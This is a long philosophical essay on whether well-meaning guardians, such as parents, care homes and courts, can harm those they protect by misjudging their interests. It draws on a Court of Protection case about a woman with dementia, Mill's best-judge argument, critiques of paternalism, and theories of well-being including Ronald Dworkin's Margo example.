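# Whether benevolent guardians can cause harm by misunderstanding the interests of those they protect

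## What is a benevolent guardian, and what counts as misreading someone's interests?

A benevolent guardian is a person or institution that has the power to decide for a dependent being, the ward, and means to use that power for the ward's own good. Parents have this role for young children, relatives and doctors for patients who cannot speak for themselves, care homes for residents with dementia, and owners for their animals. In law, a guardian is often someone a court has appointed, but the philosophical question also covers people such as mothers and nurses, who can do good or harm without a court's authority. The question is whether a guardian who sincerely wants the best for a ward can still harm it by being wrong about what is best, and if so, whether this happens often enough to change how guardians should behave.

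Kitzinger (2022), in *What good is it making someone safer*, described a hearing in the Court of Protection, which makes decisions for adults in England and Wales who lack the mental capacity to decide for themselves. The case concerned T, a woman in her nineties with Alzheimer's disease, diabetes and spinal fractures. T lived in her own flat until August 2020, when she agreed to try a care home after hospital treatment. Within weeks she was asking to go home. In May 2022 she was still in the care home and, her lawyer told the court, "extremely unhappy and distressed". The local authority opposed an early return. It doubted that carers would monitor her blood sugar correctly and pointed out that she had once needed help to get up from a chair. T's friend M, to whom T had earlier given legal power to act for her, replied that a district nurse had taught her the blood test and it was not difficult.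 The judge ordered a trial at home. He accepted that the move carried risks but thought them manageable when weighed against T's consistent, long-standing wish to go home.

Both sides appealed to T's welfare but disagreed about what it required. Another judge, Munby J, had described the difficulty in a 2007 ruling that Kitzinger quotes: "What good is it making someone safer if it merely makes them miserable?" The order in T's case does not prove that the authority had misjudged her interests, since it set up a trial, with a further hearing to review the results. But the authority could have been sincere and still wrong about what was good for her.

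### Paternalism, interests and preferences

Philosophers call it paternalism when a guardian overrides a ward, or acts without asking, for the ward's own good. Gerald Dworkin's entry *Paternalism* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives three conditions: one party interferes with another's liberty or autonomy, does so without the other's consent, and does so only because they believe the interference will improve the other's welfare or in some way promote her interests, values or good. The belief in the last condition does not have to be true. Grill (2012), in *Paternalism*, likewise observes that most definitions make benevolence a matter of motive, so an act can be paternalistic even if it benefits nobody. By these definitions, a guardian can be benevolent and still do harm.

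Paternalism has a soft and a hard form. Dworkin uses John Stuart Mill's example of a man about to walk onto a damaged bridge. A soft paternalist would stop him only to find out whether he knows about the damage, and would let him go on if he does. A hard paternalist thinks it is sometimes permissible to stop him even if he knows. Grill also counts as soft any interference with a choice that is not voluntary enough to be the person's own, including the choices of infants and, plausibly, of someone in T's condition deciding where to live. Most philosophers accept soft paternalism. The usual complaint against paternalism, that it overrides a free choice, has much less force for such wards. But the interference may still be harmful or unkind, as Grill notes, and whether it is harmful depends heavily on whether the guardian has understood the ward's interests.

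An interest is something that makes a being's life go better for that being, whether or not the being wants it. A preference is what the being wants or would choose. T's preference was clear, but her interests were in dispute. A being can want something that isn't in its interest, or not want something that is. How much interests and preferences can differ depends on one's theory of what makes a life go well, and some theories tie interests closely to wants.

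Guardians work mainly with two rules. The best interests standard tells a guardian to choose what is best for the ward, all things considered. Substituted judgment tells the guardian to choose what the ward would have chosen if able. Grill describes the reasoning this requires as an educated guess based on the person's earlier decisions and behaviour, and warns against confusing it with a guess about what a rational, informed person would choose in the same circumstances. A guess of that kind leaves out the ward's own character. In practice, a decision can draw on both rules. In T's case, English law required the judge to decide in her best interests, and he called her past and present wishes "the magnetic fact".

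### Three ways to be wrong

A locked door is a good example because guardians usually lock it for kind reasons. According to *Association between freedom of movement and health of nursing home residents*, about 80,000 people with dementia in the Netherlands live in care facilities, an estimated 50,000 of them in closed units, many of which lock their doors to protect residents who might wander off. Suppose one resident has walked outdoors every day of her adult life and still cares about this more than anything else.

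The manager of her unit may be wrong about **what is good for her**. He may think her life goes best if nothing injures her, when a daily walk would do her more good than a small reduction in risk. This is a misreading in the strict sense, because he has a false belief about his ward's good. It is hard to say how many locked doors involve such a belief. *Freedom of movement and health of nursing home residents with dementia* cites a review in which locked doors were a common and significant source of frustration for residents, but also notes that a closed environment can make residents or their caregivers feel safe. The same door may suit one resident and make her neighbour miserable. *The Moral and Gender Implications of Measures Used to Modulate the Mobility* points out that a lock also restricts everyone in the building, including residents who were never at risk of getting lost.

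He may instead be wrong about **the means**. In this case, he is right that avoiding a broken hip matters a great deal to her, but wrong that the lock will prevent one. Many people fear that more freedom of movement will lead to more falls. *From the Perspective of People with Dementia* reports that the few known studies seem to suggest the opposite. If those studies are right, a home that locks its doors to prevent falls has the right aim but the wrong method, and better data on falls could correct the mistake. The same data could not correct a misreading of her interests, because fall rates don't show how much a fall matters to this woman compared with a walk.

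A guardian may also be wrong about **whether the one they protect can feel or want at all**. A carer may assume that a resident in late dementia no longer minds confinement, or no longer minds anything. She then leaves the resident's interest in a walk out of the decision, rather than misjudging its weight against the risk, because she thinks the resident has no such interest. People can make this mistake about infants, unresponsive patients and animals too, and they can make the reverse mistake of crediting a being with wants it lacks.

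Grill distinguishes the first two errors similarly. A would-be paternalist makes a practical mistake if her interference will not achieve her aim, and a normative mistake if what it achieves is not good. Dworkin makes a parallel distinction between the errors of the person interfered with. Weak paternalists correct only a person's mistakes about means, for instance by making her wear a seatbelt when she prefers safety to convenience. Strong paternalists also correct her ends, and would make a motorcyclist wear a helmet even if he really does prefer the wind in his hair. A guardian who overrules another person's ends therefore needs to be right about ends as well as means.

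Real disputes usually mix predictions with value judgments. When the authority's lawyer called a trial at home "too great a risk to be borne", he was predicting what would happen to T's blood sugar and also judging how much danger was reasonable in T's life for the sake of being at home. Someone could accept the prediction but reject the judgment.

All three errors differ from malice, neglect and self-interest. A home that locks its doors to save on wages is acting from self-interest. A carer who forgets a promised walk is neglectful, and one who cancels it as a punishment is malicious. T's lawyer complained of months of delay and of a "history of non-compliance" with court orders. If that complaint was fair, some of T's unhappiness came from neglect and would have occurred even if everyone had understood her perfectly. Guardians can also have mixed motives, and Grill concedes that it is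 difficult to say when an act with several rationales counts as paternalistic. One rough test is to imagine the guardian with wholly pure motives and ample diligence, and to attribute to error whatever harm would still occur.

### The argument and its two conclusions

The case for thinking that benevolent guardians can do harm by misreading runs as follows.

1. A guardian has power over important parts of a ward's life.
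2. In using that power for the ward's good, the guardian acts on an estimate of the ward's interests.
3. That estimate can be false.
4. The ward often cannot correct it.
5. Acting on a false estimate can leave the ward worse off than she would otherwise have been.

Therefore a benevolent guardian can harm a ward by misreading her interests.

The argument depends heavily on the second premise. A guardian can want someone's good without knowing what it consists in, although wanting it may lead the guardian to look harder. The third premise would fail only if a ward's interests were whatever her guardian sincerely believed them to be, which nobody seriously holds. The fifth includes the word "can" because some misreadings do no damage. For example, a daughter might move her father to the seaside because she wrongly believes he loves the sea, and he might thrive there because he likes the neighbours.

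The fourth premise is not strictly necessary, since a guardian can do harm before a ward manages to object, but it explains why mistakes last. T could speak and said the same thing for many months, yet almost eighteen months passed between M's first approach to the authority, in December 2020, and the judge's order. An infant or a dog cannot instruct a lawyer, and many adults have no one like M to help them.

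These premises establish only the weak claim that such harm can happen. A single genuine case is enough to make it true, and it is hard to deny. It also gives a guardian little guidance, because surgeons and bus drivers can cause harm too. The much stronger and more interesting claim is that guardians err so often, or so badly, that they should usually hold back.

That conclusion depends on facts the premises do not contain, including how often guardians misread their wards, how much wards lose when this happens, and how much they gain when the guardian is right. It also depends on how well wards would do alone, because a guardian who is wrong a third of the time may still do better than the ward would. Mill thought that people generally know their own interests best, and if he was right about a given group of wards, the comparison favours leaving them to choose. But some wards cannot choose.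 Someone has to decide for a newborn, and declining to treat an unconscious patient is itself a decision about her.

Dworkin, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, supposes for argument's sake that state paternalism almost always does more harm than good. Even then, the state should sometimes interfere if it can identify the rare good cases in advance and if allowing those exceptions does no further damage. If it can't tell the good cases from the bad ones, a person who judges rules by their consequences should reject both a rule allowing interference and case-by-case discretion. The strong claim therefore depends on both how many mistakes guardians make and how well they can recognise them.

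Grill considers an argument of this kind the most promising defence of a general opposition to paternalism. It combines the reasons against interference with a "large enough dose of pessimism" about people's selfishness, corruption and incompetence at benefiting others. Selfishness and corruption are largely ruled out here, because a benevolent guardian is by definition not selfish, and one who has become corrupt is no longer benevolent. The strong claim about misreading therefore has to rest on incompetence alone. It also has to hold up against Grill's counterexamples, in which a small interference does enormous good, such as forcing someone back from a cliff edge and so saving them from certain death.

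### Objections that would survive a perfect reading

Some objections to guardianship have nothing to do with error. They would apply to a guardian who knew the ward's interests completely.

In *Theory and Practice* (1793), the German philosopher Immanuel Kant imagined a government that treats its people as a father treats his children, deciding how they ought to be happy. He called it "the greatest conceivable despotism", even though its ruler was benevolent. Kant also believed that people disagree about what happiness is, so no general law can rest on it, which is close to a worry about misreading their interests. But his main complaint is that such a government suspends its subjects' freedom, and it would do so even if it made every one of them happy. This complaint concerns people capable of having rights whom the state treats like immature children, so it does not obviously count against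 looking after actual children.

Fox (2019), in *What's Special About the Insult of Paternalism?*, sets out Seana Shiffrin's view that a paternalist substitutes her own judgment or agency for another person's, within that person's legitimate sphere, because she regards her own as in some respect superior. Shiffrin holds that the wrong lies in the "special, generally impermissible, insult to autonomous agents" that this conveys. In Fox's example, Angus wants to give up smoking, and his brother Malcolm, knowing that Angus weakens at the sight of his favourite brand, buys up the stock in the local shops each morning. Malcolm is right about what Angus wants and may well be right about how to achieve it, but he has still treated his brother like a child.

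Fox agrees that there is an insult but sees it as an ordinary failure of respect, which real care softens. He thinks that care also gives even a mistaken paternalist a partial excuse. That seems right about blame, but the excuse doesn't lessen the harm to the ward who has lost two years in the wrong place. Grill doubts that the benevolent motive adds the insult, because then it would be better to interfere with someone on a whim than for her own sake, which is hard to believe.

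Republican political philosophers, of whom Philip Pettit is the leading living exponent, object to a guardian's power itself. Pettit (2024), in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, defines freedom as not being subject to the will of another, "even a benevolent other". He pictures a person before a row of open doors and a doorkeeper who could shut any of them at will. She may walk through any door, but only because the doorkeeper lets her. The traditional example is slavery. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, explains that for the Romans a slave lacked freedom however much latitude the master gave. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* entry adds the example of a slave who learns to read his master's moods and so suffers less and less interference. His life improves, but it would be odd to say that he is becoming free. Prospect's *Just Freedom*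 gives a domestic example from Henrik Ibsen's *A Doll's House*, in which Torvald denies his wife Nora nothing and yet controls her. Robert Sparrow extends this reasoning to artificial intelligence, arguing that people who lived at the mercy of a friendly superintelligent machine would still be unfree.

One objection is that parents have this sort of power over small children, and most children are much better off for it. The entry on republicanism answers that a relationship can be valuable as a whole even if some parts of it are not. Children's rights reduced parents' unchecked power and made families better, even though no law could remove that power entirely without destroying family life. This answer is persuasive up to a point, but it makes freedom from domination one good among several, which a guardian may have to trade against safety or health.

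For republicans, power is objectionable when nothing checks it. In Pettit's example of properly controlled power, Bob keeps the key to Andrea's alcohol cupboard on her instructions and must answer to her for how he uses it. M's authority over T began in a similar way, since T chose her. T did not choose the local authority, and the main check on its power was the court. The hearing limited what the local authority could do to T, and it also gave someone the chance to tell the local authority that it had misunderstood her.

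## Are people better judges of their own good than those who protect them?

Philosophers have argued for more than two thousand years about whether people who know more should decide for people who know less. Plato made the classic case that they should in the *Republic*, written in the fourth century BC. His character Socrates describes a city ruled by guardians, a small class who train for decades to understand what is good. Plato justifies their power by comparing governing to skilled work. A sick man goes to a doctor and doesn't ask his neighbours to vote on the treatment. A ship should be steered by a navigator who has studied the stars and winds rather than by whichever sailor wins the fight for the helm. Plato thought governing was harder than medicine or navigation, so it made even less sense to leave it to untrained people.

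Plato also argued that a true ruler aims at the good of the ruled, just as a doctor, acting as a doctor, aims at the patient's health. His guardians may not own land or money, which removes some of the usual temptations. Late in the *Republic*, Socrates holds that everyone does better under the rule of reason, preferably their own but otherwise somebody else's. He points to the way adults govern children until the children can govern themselves.

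The American political scientist Robert Dahl (1998), in *On Democracy*, rejects the case for guardianship but states it generously. Guardians claim only to know better what is good for everyone and how to bring it about. They need not think that their own interests matter more than anyone else's. They point out that children are poor judges of their own interests, that most adults come to regret some of their decisions, and that nearly everyone trusts experts with their health and sometimes with their lives.

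Medicine is an imperfect comparison, though, because a doctor can know better than her patient how to cure an infection without knowing how much the patient would give up for the cure. Plato's guardians need both kinds of knowledge, since they claim to know the good itself and not only how to reach an agreed end. They gain this knowledge at about fifty, after many years of mathematics, philosophy and public service, but such an education may not teach anyone what T's flat was worth to her.

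### Mill's reply

John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) contains the best-known answer. Mill held that society may use force against a competent adult only to prevent harm to others, never merely for the adult's own good. One of his reasons, which philosophers call the best-judge argument, is that people should be free to choose for themselves because they know their own good better than others do. He supported this argument with claims about knowledge, motive and how outsiders reason.

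People know more about their own feelings and circumstances than anyone else does. Mill wrote that the most ordinary man or woman has "means of knowledge immeasurably surpassing" other people's in these matters. A man knows directly whether his work bores him or his knee hurts on the stairs, while everyone else has to infer it from what he says and does.

The individual also cares more about his own good than others do. He will enjoy or suffer the result, so he has the most reason to think hard about it and notice if it goes wrong. Mill thought other people's interest in his welfare was trifling by comparison, "except in cases of strong personal attachment", and society's interest in him even smaller.

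Outsiders who overrule someone have to rely on a general presumption about what is good for people like him, because a law cannot account for the details of each person's life. The presumption may be false. Mill thought that even if it is true of most people, outsiders are as likely as not to misapply it.

Mill concluded that when the public interferes in purely personal conduct, "the odds are that it interferes wrongly, and in the wrong place", and he called this the strongest argument against such interference. His examples involve sincere majorities. People who banned pork in a mostly Muslim country would be acting on real revulsion and belief. Most Spaniards of his day thought any worship outside the Catholic Church an offence against God, and the Puritans of New England tried to suppress music, dancing and the theatre. Mill thought that such majorities mistake their own preferences for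 knowledge of what is good for others, a habit that psychologists now study as projection.

None of this requires people to be good at running their lives. Mill expected them to make mistakes, but he thought the mistakes would do less damage than a power to prevent them. He also allowed the guardian to argue, warn and plead. This is important because a guardian with better information can share it, and if the ward understands it and still disagrees, the two probably disagree about what matters.

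### The people Mill left out

Mill applied his doctrine only to people "in the maturity of their faculties", which excluded children. He also excluded what he called backward states of society, whose members he compared to minors. He considered despotism legitimate for them if it aimed at their improvement and achieved it, and he thought the best they could hope for was "an Akbar or a Charlemagne". Mill had helped to govern some of these people during his thirty-five years at the East India Company.

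Mill's premises support the exception for young children fairly well. A four-year-old knows a vaccination hurts but does not know what measles is. Her parents usually have the strong personal attachment he allowed for, and they see her every day, so they depend much less on generalisations than a legislature does. His premises support the exception less well as children grow. A girl of fifteen may know far better than her parents how school makes her feel. A fixed age of majority is also a general presumption, and it fits some people badly.

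The same premises do not support Mill's exception for whole peoples. A weaver in Bengal knew his own feelings and circumstances as well as a clerk in London knew his, and had just as much reason to care how his life went. The officials who ruled him were about as remote from his life as anyone could be. By Mill's reasoning, they should have been among the least reliable guardians. He came close to admitting this in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), where he observed that foreign rulers cannot judge from their own feelings how a measure will affect the people they rule.

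Mill based the exception on a different idea, that liberty is useful only where free and equal discussion can improve people. But even if some society had been incapable of such discussion, a foreign despot would not necessarily have understood its members' interests. Mill needed the despot to understand them, because he justified despotism by its results. His views on voting contain a similar tension, because he limited majority rule partly for the people's own good. *Democracy and Liberty in Mill’s Theory of Government* argues that this is inconsistent with the antipaternalism of *On Liberty*.

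### What expertise leaves out

To choose well for another person, a guardian would have to know that person's ends, how much of one she would give up for another, the likely results of each course of action, and how much risk is worth taking. Dahl argues that expertise supplies only part of this knowledge, because choosing between ends such as health, happiness and security is an ethical judgment. Good ends conflict, and evidence about consequences is necessary but never enough to settle how much of one to sacrifice for another. Even people who agree on the end often disagree about the means, and Dahl doubts that any group has the expertise to give definite answers to questions such as how best to protect children's interests. He would therefore let a doctor diagnose a patient and recommend treatment, but not decide whether the patient receives it.

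Dahl (1985), in *Las armas nucleares*, a lecture he gave in Chile, illustrates the problem of risk with a hypothetical choice between two nuclear strategies. One offers a substantial chance of avoiding nuclear war indefinitely, but if war came, it would kill almost everyone in the United States. The other makes war considerably more likely, but the war would kill perhaps a quarter of the population. Specialists may be able to narrow down the probabilities a little, but their expertise cannot settle which gamble to take, because that depends partly on whether one would rather pursue the best outcome or avoid the worst. The dispute over T involved the same kind of choice on a small scale.

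Experts also share the ordinary weaknesses of human judgment. Dahl describes an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. The first would save 200 people for certain. The second had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Most people chose the first. When the researchers described the same options in terms of deaths, most people chose the second, and sophisticated respondents switched as often as naive ones.

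Dahl's argument applies only partly to a single ward, because he is arguing against complete and final authority over a state, which is far more than a parent or a care home has. He accepts that parents must act as guardians and that some adults need guardians too, although he wants an independent judicial finding first for adults because the potential for abuse is so obvious. Ethics is not a science, but that doesn't mean everyone is equally good at it. In *The democracy and substantive justice*, Shaveko rejects Dahl's claim that the people are as competent in moral matters as any elite, and argues that governing takes virtues and skills that some people inevitably have more of than others. Shaveko may be right, but even a guardian with excellent moral judgment would have to find out how a particular ward weighs safety against company.

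Dahl's most relevant historical example comes from Mill, who wrote in 1861 that Parliament hardly ever looked at a question "with the eyes of a workingman". Mill thought its members saw every labour question from the employer's side, but he did not accuse them of deliberately sacrificing workers' interests to their own. A well-meaning guardian can misread a ward's interests in the same way. Dahl's other examples, such as slavery, involve so much self-interest that they are weak evidence about sincere guardians.

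### From an absolute rule to a presumption

Mill wanted a rule without exceptions for competent adults, but critics soon doubted that facts about who knows best could support one. The Victorian lawyer James Fitzjames Stephen asked for proof that most adults know their interests so well, and pursue them so steadily, that compulsion could never benefit them. In *Law, Liberty and Morality* (1963), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart described a general decline in the belief that individuals know their own interests best. He thought Mill had credited the average person with the psychology of "a middle-aged man whose desires are relatively fixed", who knows what satisfies him and pursues it when he can.

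A belief can become less common without being false, so Hart's remark proves little by itself. Pope cites later writers who complain that Hart never developed it into a doctrine. But Hart does identify people for whom Mill's claim about knowledge is doubtful. Young people's desires are still changing, and some adults want whatever an advertisement or companion last suggested.

In his essay *Paternalism*, Gerald Dworkin reconstructs Mill's argument as follows. Restraint is an evil, so anyone who proposes it must justify it. If the conduct affects only the person himself, the justification has to be his own good. But compulsion either fails to promote his good or brings evils that outweigh the benefit. Mill therefore concludes that a person's own good is never a sufficient reason to compel him.

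The argument depends on the claim that compulsion never does a person more good than harm. Dworkin points out that this is a factual claim, which could turn out to be false in any given case. Making people wear seat belts, or preventing a man from selling himself into slavery, may well be a lesser evil than not interfering. Mill's observations can support only a presumption in favour of leaving people alone, which Dworkin considers fairly weak, given plausible assumptions about human psychology.

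In *Principles of Political Economy*, Mill himself adopted only a presumption in favour of people's own judgment. Dworkin notes that Mill made letting people alone the general practice but allowed "very large and conspicuous exceptions". People without education may not see what they are missing. People also judge badly when they commit themselves irrevocably to something they have not tried, because the presumption holds only where their judgment rests on actual, and especially present, personal experience. Dworkin thinks that *On Liberty* is stricter because Mill also valued choosing for its own sake, however foolish the choice. That may be a good reason to leave adults alone, but it doesn't show whether they or their guardians are right about their good.

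*Mill versus Paternalism* (Arneson, 1980) defended Mill's ban on paternalism, on its best interpretation, against critics such as Dworkin. By 2005 the philosopher Richard Arneson had changed his mind. His *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* calls an absolute ban "fanaticism", because the interference may be slight and the good at stake enormous. He imagines young people who walk in the woods during the hunting season without bright clothing, for the thrill of it. They fully understand the danger, their insurance would cover any injury, and the hunters would not be upset by shooting one of them. Even with no burden on anyone else, Arneson finds a law requiring bright clothing obviously sensible. Anyone who agrees with him has to deny that these hikers are the final authority on whether the thrill is worth the risk.

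Arneson regards voluntary choice as an imperfect tool for getting a good life. A lucky person can live very well without ever choosing carefully, and an unlucky one can make a series of free, well-informed choices that all end in disaster. He also objects that debates about paternalism overlook how much people differ in their ability to choose. Some are much worse at it through no fault of their own, and a rule against interfering with anyone's choices benefits good choosers but harms bad ones.

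This is a serious objection to Mill, who made his claim about the most ordinary man or woman without allowing for differences between people. But it does not show that guardians should take over, because someone would still have to decide who chooses well and who doesn't. A guardian who has misread a ward's interests will tend to treat the ward's disagreement as further evidence of poor judgment. The worse the misreading, the more often the two will disagree, and the less competent the ward will seem to the guardian.

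### Where the ward remains the authority

The political philosopher Jonathan Quong opposes paternalism but rejects the argument that people are the best judges of their own good, according to *What is wrong with anti-paternalism?* (Sládeček, 2024). He thinks other people can sometimes know better than a person both what goals are good for her and how to reach them. Faulty logic may lead her to choose the wrong route to a goal, and a neurosis may lead her to build her whole life around an unrealistic one. Quong also rejects the argument that autonomy outranks welfare. That argument permits interference to protect a person's capacity for autonomy, and so many activities might damage this capacity, from taking hard drugs to eating fatty food and mountaineering, that the exception could undo the rule against paternalism. He argues instead that paternalism is presumptively wrong because it denies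 people's equal moral status. This objection would apply even to a guardian who judged a person's interests correctly.

Sládeček thinks that Quong has dismissed the best-judge argument too quickly. Critics who say that others know best usually have in mind health, productivity or the future development of someone's capacities, and outsiders may well know more about those. They are much less likely to know better which activities suit someone's character and satisfy his ambitions. Most people may think stamp collecting trivial, but they are in no position to tell a collector that it doesn't bring him peace and joy. The same goes for a man who spends fifteen minutes a day counting blades of grass because it calms him. Sládeček gives such people an authority that outsiders cannot override, as long as the activity harms nobody else, does not debilitate the person and does not take over his life.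 He admits that this domain is "narrow and trivial" and that the argument does not cover a person's well-being as a whole.

The domain may be narrow, but it matters to many wards. A care home resident has few large decisions left to make. How well her life goes depends a great deal on when she gets up, who sits beside her at lunch and whether she goes outside, and she knows better than the staff what she likes. Sládeček's version implies that T was the authority on how unhappy she was in the care home, which the judge needed to know to weigh the risks sensibly. It would not have settled her case, because living at home put her health at risk.

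### Whether planners can correct other people's mistakes

Behavioural economists study the systematic errors people make when they choose, such as giving too much weight to the present, overrating their own chances and sticking with whatever option they already have. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein has made more use of these findings against Mill than almost anyone. In a book review excerpted in HotAir's *It's for your own good* (2013), he notes that many people believe the findings undercut the foundations of Mill's principle, because they reveal frequent and sometimes extremely damaging mistakes. The book, *Against Autonomy* by the philosopher Sarah Conly, uses the same evidence to defend outright coercion. Sunstein generally prefers measures that leave people free to choose, such as enrolling workers in a pension plan unless they opt out.

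According to Sunstein, Conly objects that Mill failed to distinguish means from ends. Most people know they want to be healthy and live long, but they eat too much because portions are large. If this is the typical mistake, the evidence weakens Mill's view of how well people pursue their interests, but not his view that they know their own feelings.

Many real mistakes are harder to classify. Dworkin compares three smokers. The first doesn't know how much smoking shortens life, so he needs information. The second knows the facts and wants to stop but lacks the willpower, so coercion would help him reach a goal he already has. The third knows the facts but gives them too little weight because the danger is remote. To correct him, someone has to decide how much a distant illness should count against a cigarette today, which is no longer a question about means.

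In *The Knowledge Problem of New Paternalism* (2009), the economists Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman argue that evidence that people make mistakes is not enough to justify correcting them. The planners aim to improve people's choices by those people's own standards. To do this, a planner would have to know what someone would prefer without the errors, how strong her bias is, what she already does to control it, how it interacts with her other biases, and how she will react to the policy. People differ in all these respects, and a general policy cannot adjust to each person.

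A man who tends to overeat may already control this by not keeping biscuits in the house. A tax designed for the average overeater then pushes him to cut back more than he needs to, and he may drop his own rule because the tax seems to make it unnecessary. His neighbour, who has no bias and just likes biscuits, has to pay the tax too. Biases can also offset each other. Someone who overrates his talents and is too frightened of failure may make roughly the right career choices until an adviser cures him of the fear.

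This is a much more detailed version of Mill's point about general presumptions. It counts most against finely adjusted policies and less against simple ones. A parent can know to keep bleach out of a toddler's reach without measuring the toddler's preferences, and a seat belt law barely inconveniences even the most careful driver. It also counts less against a guardian with a single ward, such as the man's daughter, who can find out about the biscuits by looking in his cupboard.

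### What a guardian's ignorance is worth

Rizzo and Whitman list what a planner doesn't know, while Sunstein lists the mistakes people make when choosing for themselves. Neither list is enough to show who is the better judge of a person's good, because that requires comparing the two. A guardian's ignorance is a reason to hold back only if the person being protected knows more.

Guardians and wards should be compared on the decisions they disagree about, because a guardian overrides a ward only in those cases. Their overall records can mislead. Suppose a daughter and her father each judge a hundred yes-or-no decisions about his life, and she is right about eighty and he about seventy. They might both be right in sixty cases and both wrong in ten. In the other thirty they disagree, and she is right in twenty and he in ten. If she always gets her way, he gains twenty good decisions and loses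 ten. But if the twenty concern vitamins and warm clothes, and the ten include where he lives and whom he sees, he is worse off even though she is right more often.

A guardian can also ask her ward. If she listens, she adds his knowledge to her own and can do better than either of them would alone. She loses this advantage if she assumes he has nothing to tell her.

Mill's conclusion fails when the ward is a small child or has severe dementia, because she cannot safely make the decision herself. Some of his premises still hold. A baby with an ear infection is in pain whether or not anyone has noticed, and a woman with severe dementia can be cold or frightened without being able to say so. But they don't understand consequences, and often don't understand their circumstances either. The woman may be trying to leave the building because she believes that her children, now in their sixties,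 are waiting for her at the school gate. Her distress is real, but going to the school would not relieve it for long. As Mill's remark about present experience suggests, a ward's reactions are good evidence of what is happening to her now but poor evidence of what will happen in ten years. The remark also applies to guardians, since a son who moves his mother permanently into a care home has never lived in one with dementia.

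The ward still has the most at stake, and so the most reason to think the problem through, but she can no longer do so. Someone who loves her can partly make up for this, but an official with a large caseload will find it harder, however kind he is.

Generalisations become more dangerous, because the ward is less able to correct them. "People with dementia wander" is the kind of presumption Mill distrusted. His reasoning therefore favours guardians who know the ward well, at least on what she enjoys or cannot stand. A stranger with medical training may be the better judge of questions such as how to control her diabetes.

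Children will eventually be able to judge what their guardians did. Dworkin describes a parent's restrictions as a wager that the child will come to see their wisdom, and he treats this as a moral limit on parental power. A woman with severe dementia will probably never be able to judge her guardian's decisions in this way. Her guardian has to rely on what she used to want and how she behaves now, such as whether she seems calmer when someone unlocks the door.

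## Does the answer depend on what makes a life go well?

A woman with dementia may have said all her life that she would rather die than live in a care home, yet now spend her afternoons in one, humming and folding napkins. Her guardian has to decide whether her earlier wishes or her present behavior is the better guide to what is good for her. That depends partly on what makes a life go well for the person living it.

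Philosophers use "well-being" to mean what is ultimately good for someone, so it doesn't include money, which is good for what it buys. Both the Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* divide theories of well-being into hedonism, desire theories and objective list theories. A guardian would have to find out something different under each theory.

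### What a guardian would have to know

Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasure than pain, counting every kind of enjoyment and suffering. A hedonist guardian needs to know how the ward feels now and how she would feel under each option. As Mill argued, she knows her present feelings far better than he does. But a guardian who has watched many people settle into care homes may predict her future feelings better than she can. He misunderstands her interests if he wrongly thinks an experience is pleasant or harmless for her. For example, he might think a quiet single room soothes her when it makes her lonely.

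People may overlook even severe pain. Francis (2001), in *Decisionmaking at the End of Life*, cites a study by Sean Morrison and Albert Siu in which patients with dementia were less likely to receive pain medication than patients whose minds were intact. Only 24% of those with dementia and a broken hip had standing orders for painkillers. The figures don't show why. Some doctors may have misunderstood these patients, believing they felt less pain, while others may have waited for requests that the patients never made.

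Desire theorists hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what she wants. On the standard version, a desire is satisfied when the thing she wants happens, even if she never finds out. Because people want some things out of ignorance, many desire theorists count only what a person would want if she were well informed and thinking clearly. A ward usually knows better than her guardian what she actually wants, but she has less of an advantage in judging what she would want if she knew more, particularly when her guardian already knows the facts she lacks.

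A guardian who accepts a desire theory misunderstands his ward's interests if he is wrong about what she wants or how much she wants it. Francis discusses patients who try to pull out their feeding tubes. A nurse might take this as a wish to have the tube removed, or even to die. The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser warns that observers tend to read their own understanding into such behaviour, when the patient may only find the tube uncomfortable and may need one that fits better.

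Objective list theorists hold that some things are good for a person whether or not she wants or enjoys them. Typical examples are friendship, knowledge, health and achievement, and most lists also include pleasure. A guardian has to know what belongs on the list, how much each item matters, and how much of it the ward has. The ward has no special access to what belongs on the list, so this account is the most favourable to guardians. It also makes some of their errors harder to detect. A hedonist guardian who thinks solitude is good for his ward has to change his mind if it makes her miserable, but one who has put solitude on his list can maintain that she is better off despite her misery.

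Francis retells a story from the bioethicist Stephen Post that shows how the accounts differ. A nursing home resident mistook another resident for her dead husband and wanted to live with him. Her daughter refused consent because she thought it would make a "mockery" of her parents' loving marriage. A hedonist would ask whether the mother was happier with this man, and how upset she would be if she realised her mistake. A desire theorist would have to work out what she wanted. Nobody could give her back her husband, but if she wanted this man's company, she could have it. An objective list theorist would count the companionship as good for her, though perhaps less good than usual because she was wrong about who he was.

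Francis adds that the mother may have liked in this man the same traits she had loved in her husband. If so, her new attachment in a sense honoured the old one, and the daughter misjudged it even by her own standard of loyalty. The daughter may also have been thinking more of her father's memory than of her mother's good. In that case, if she made a mistake, it was not that she misunderstood her mother's interests.

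### Margo

The best-known dispute about past and present interests concerns Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease whom Andrew Firlik met when he was a medical student. She painted the same picture every day, read her mystery novel in seemingly random order, and didn't appear to remember people's names. Firlik thought her one of the happiest people he had ever known. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (not Gerald Dworkin) asked readers to imagine that years earlier, while still competent, Margo had signed an advance directive, a document giving instructions for her later care, in which she refused all lifesaving treatment if she developed dementia. Suppose she now catches pneumonia, which antibiotics would probably cure.

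Ronald Dworkin thought that her guardian should let her die. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making*, his argument distinguishes two kinds of interest. Experiential interests are in having enjoyable experiences and avoiding unpleasant ones. Critical interests are in having what one values become a reality, such as a parent's interest in her child's success. A critical interest can be satisfied without the person knowing it. For example, if a sailor cares deeply about his wooden boat, it makes sense to preserve it for his sake even after he dies.

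Dworkin believed that critical interests matter more than experiential ones, that Margo could no longer form new critical interests, and that she was still the same person who had signed the directive. He concluded that her earlier critical interest in avoiding a demented old age was still her most important interest, even though she no longer understood it. He compared the last stage of a life to the last scene of a play, which can affect the quality of the whole work.

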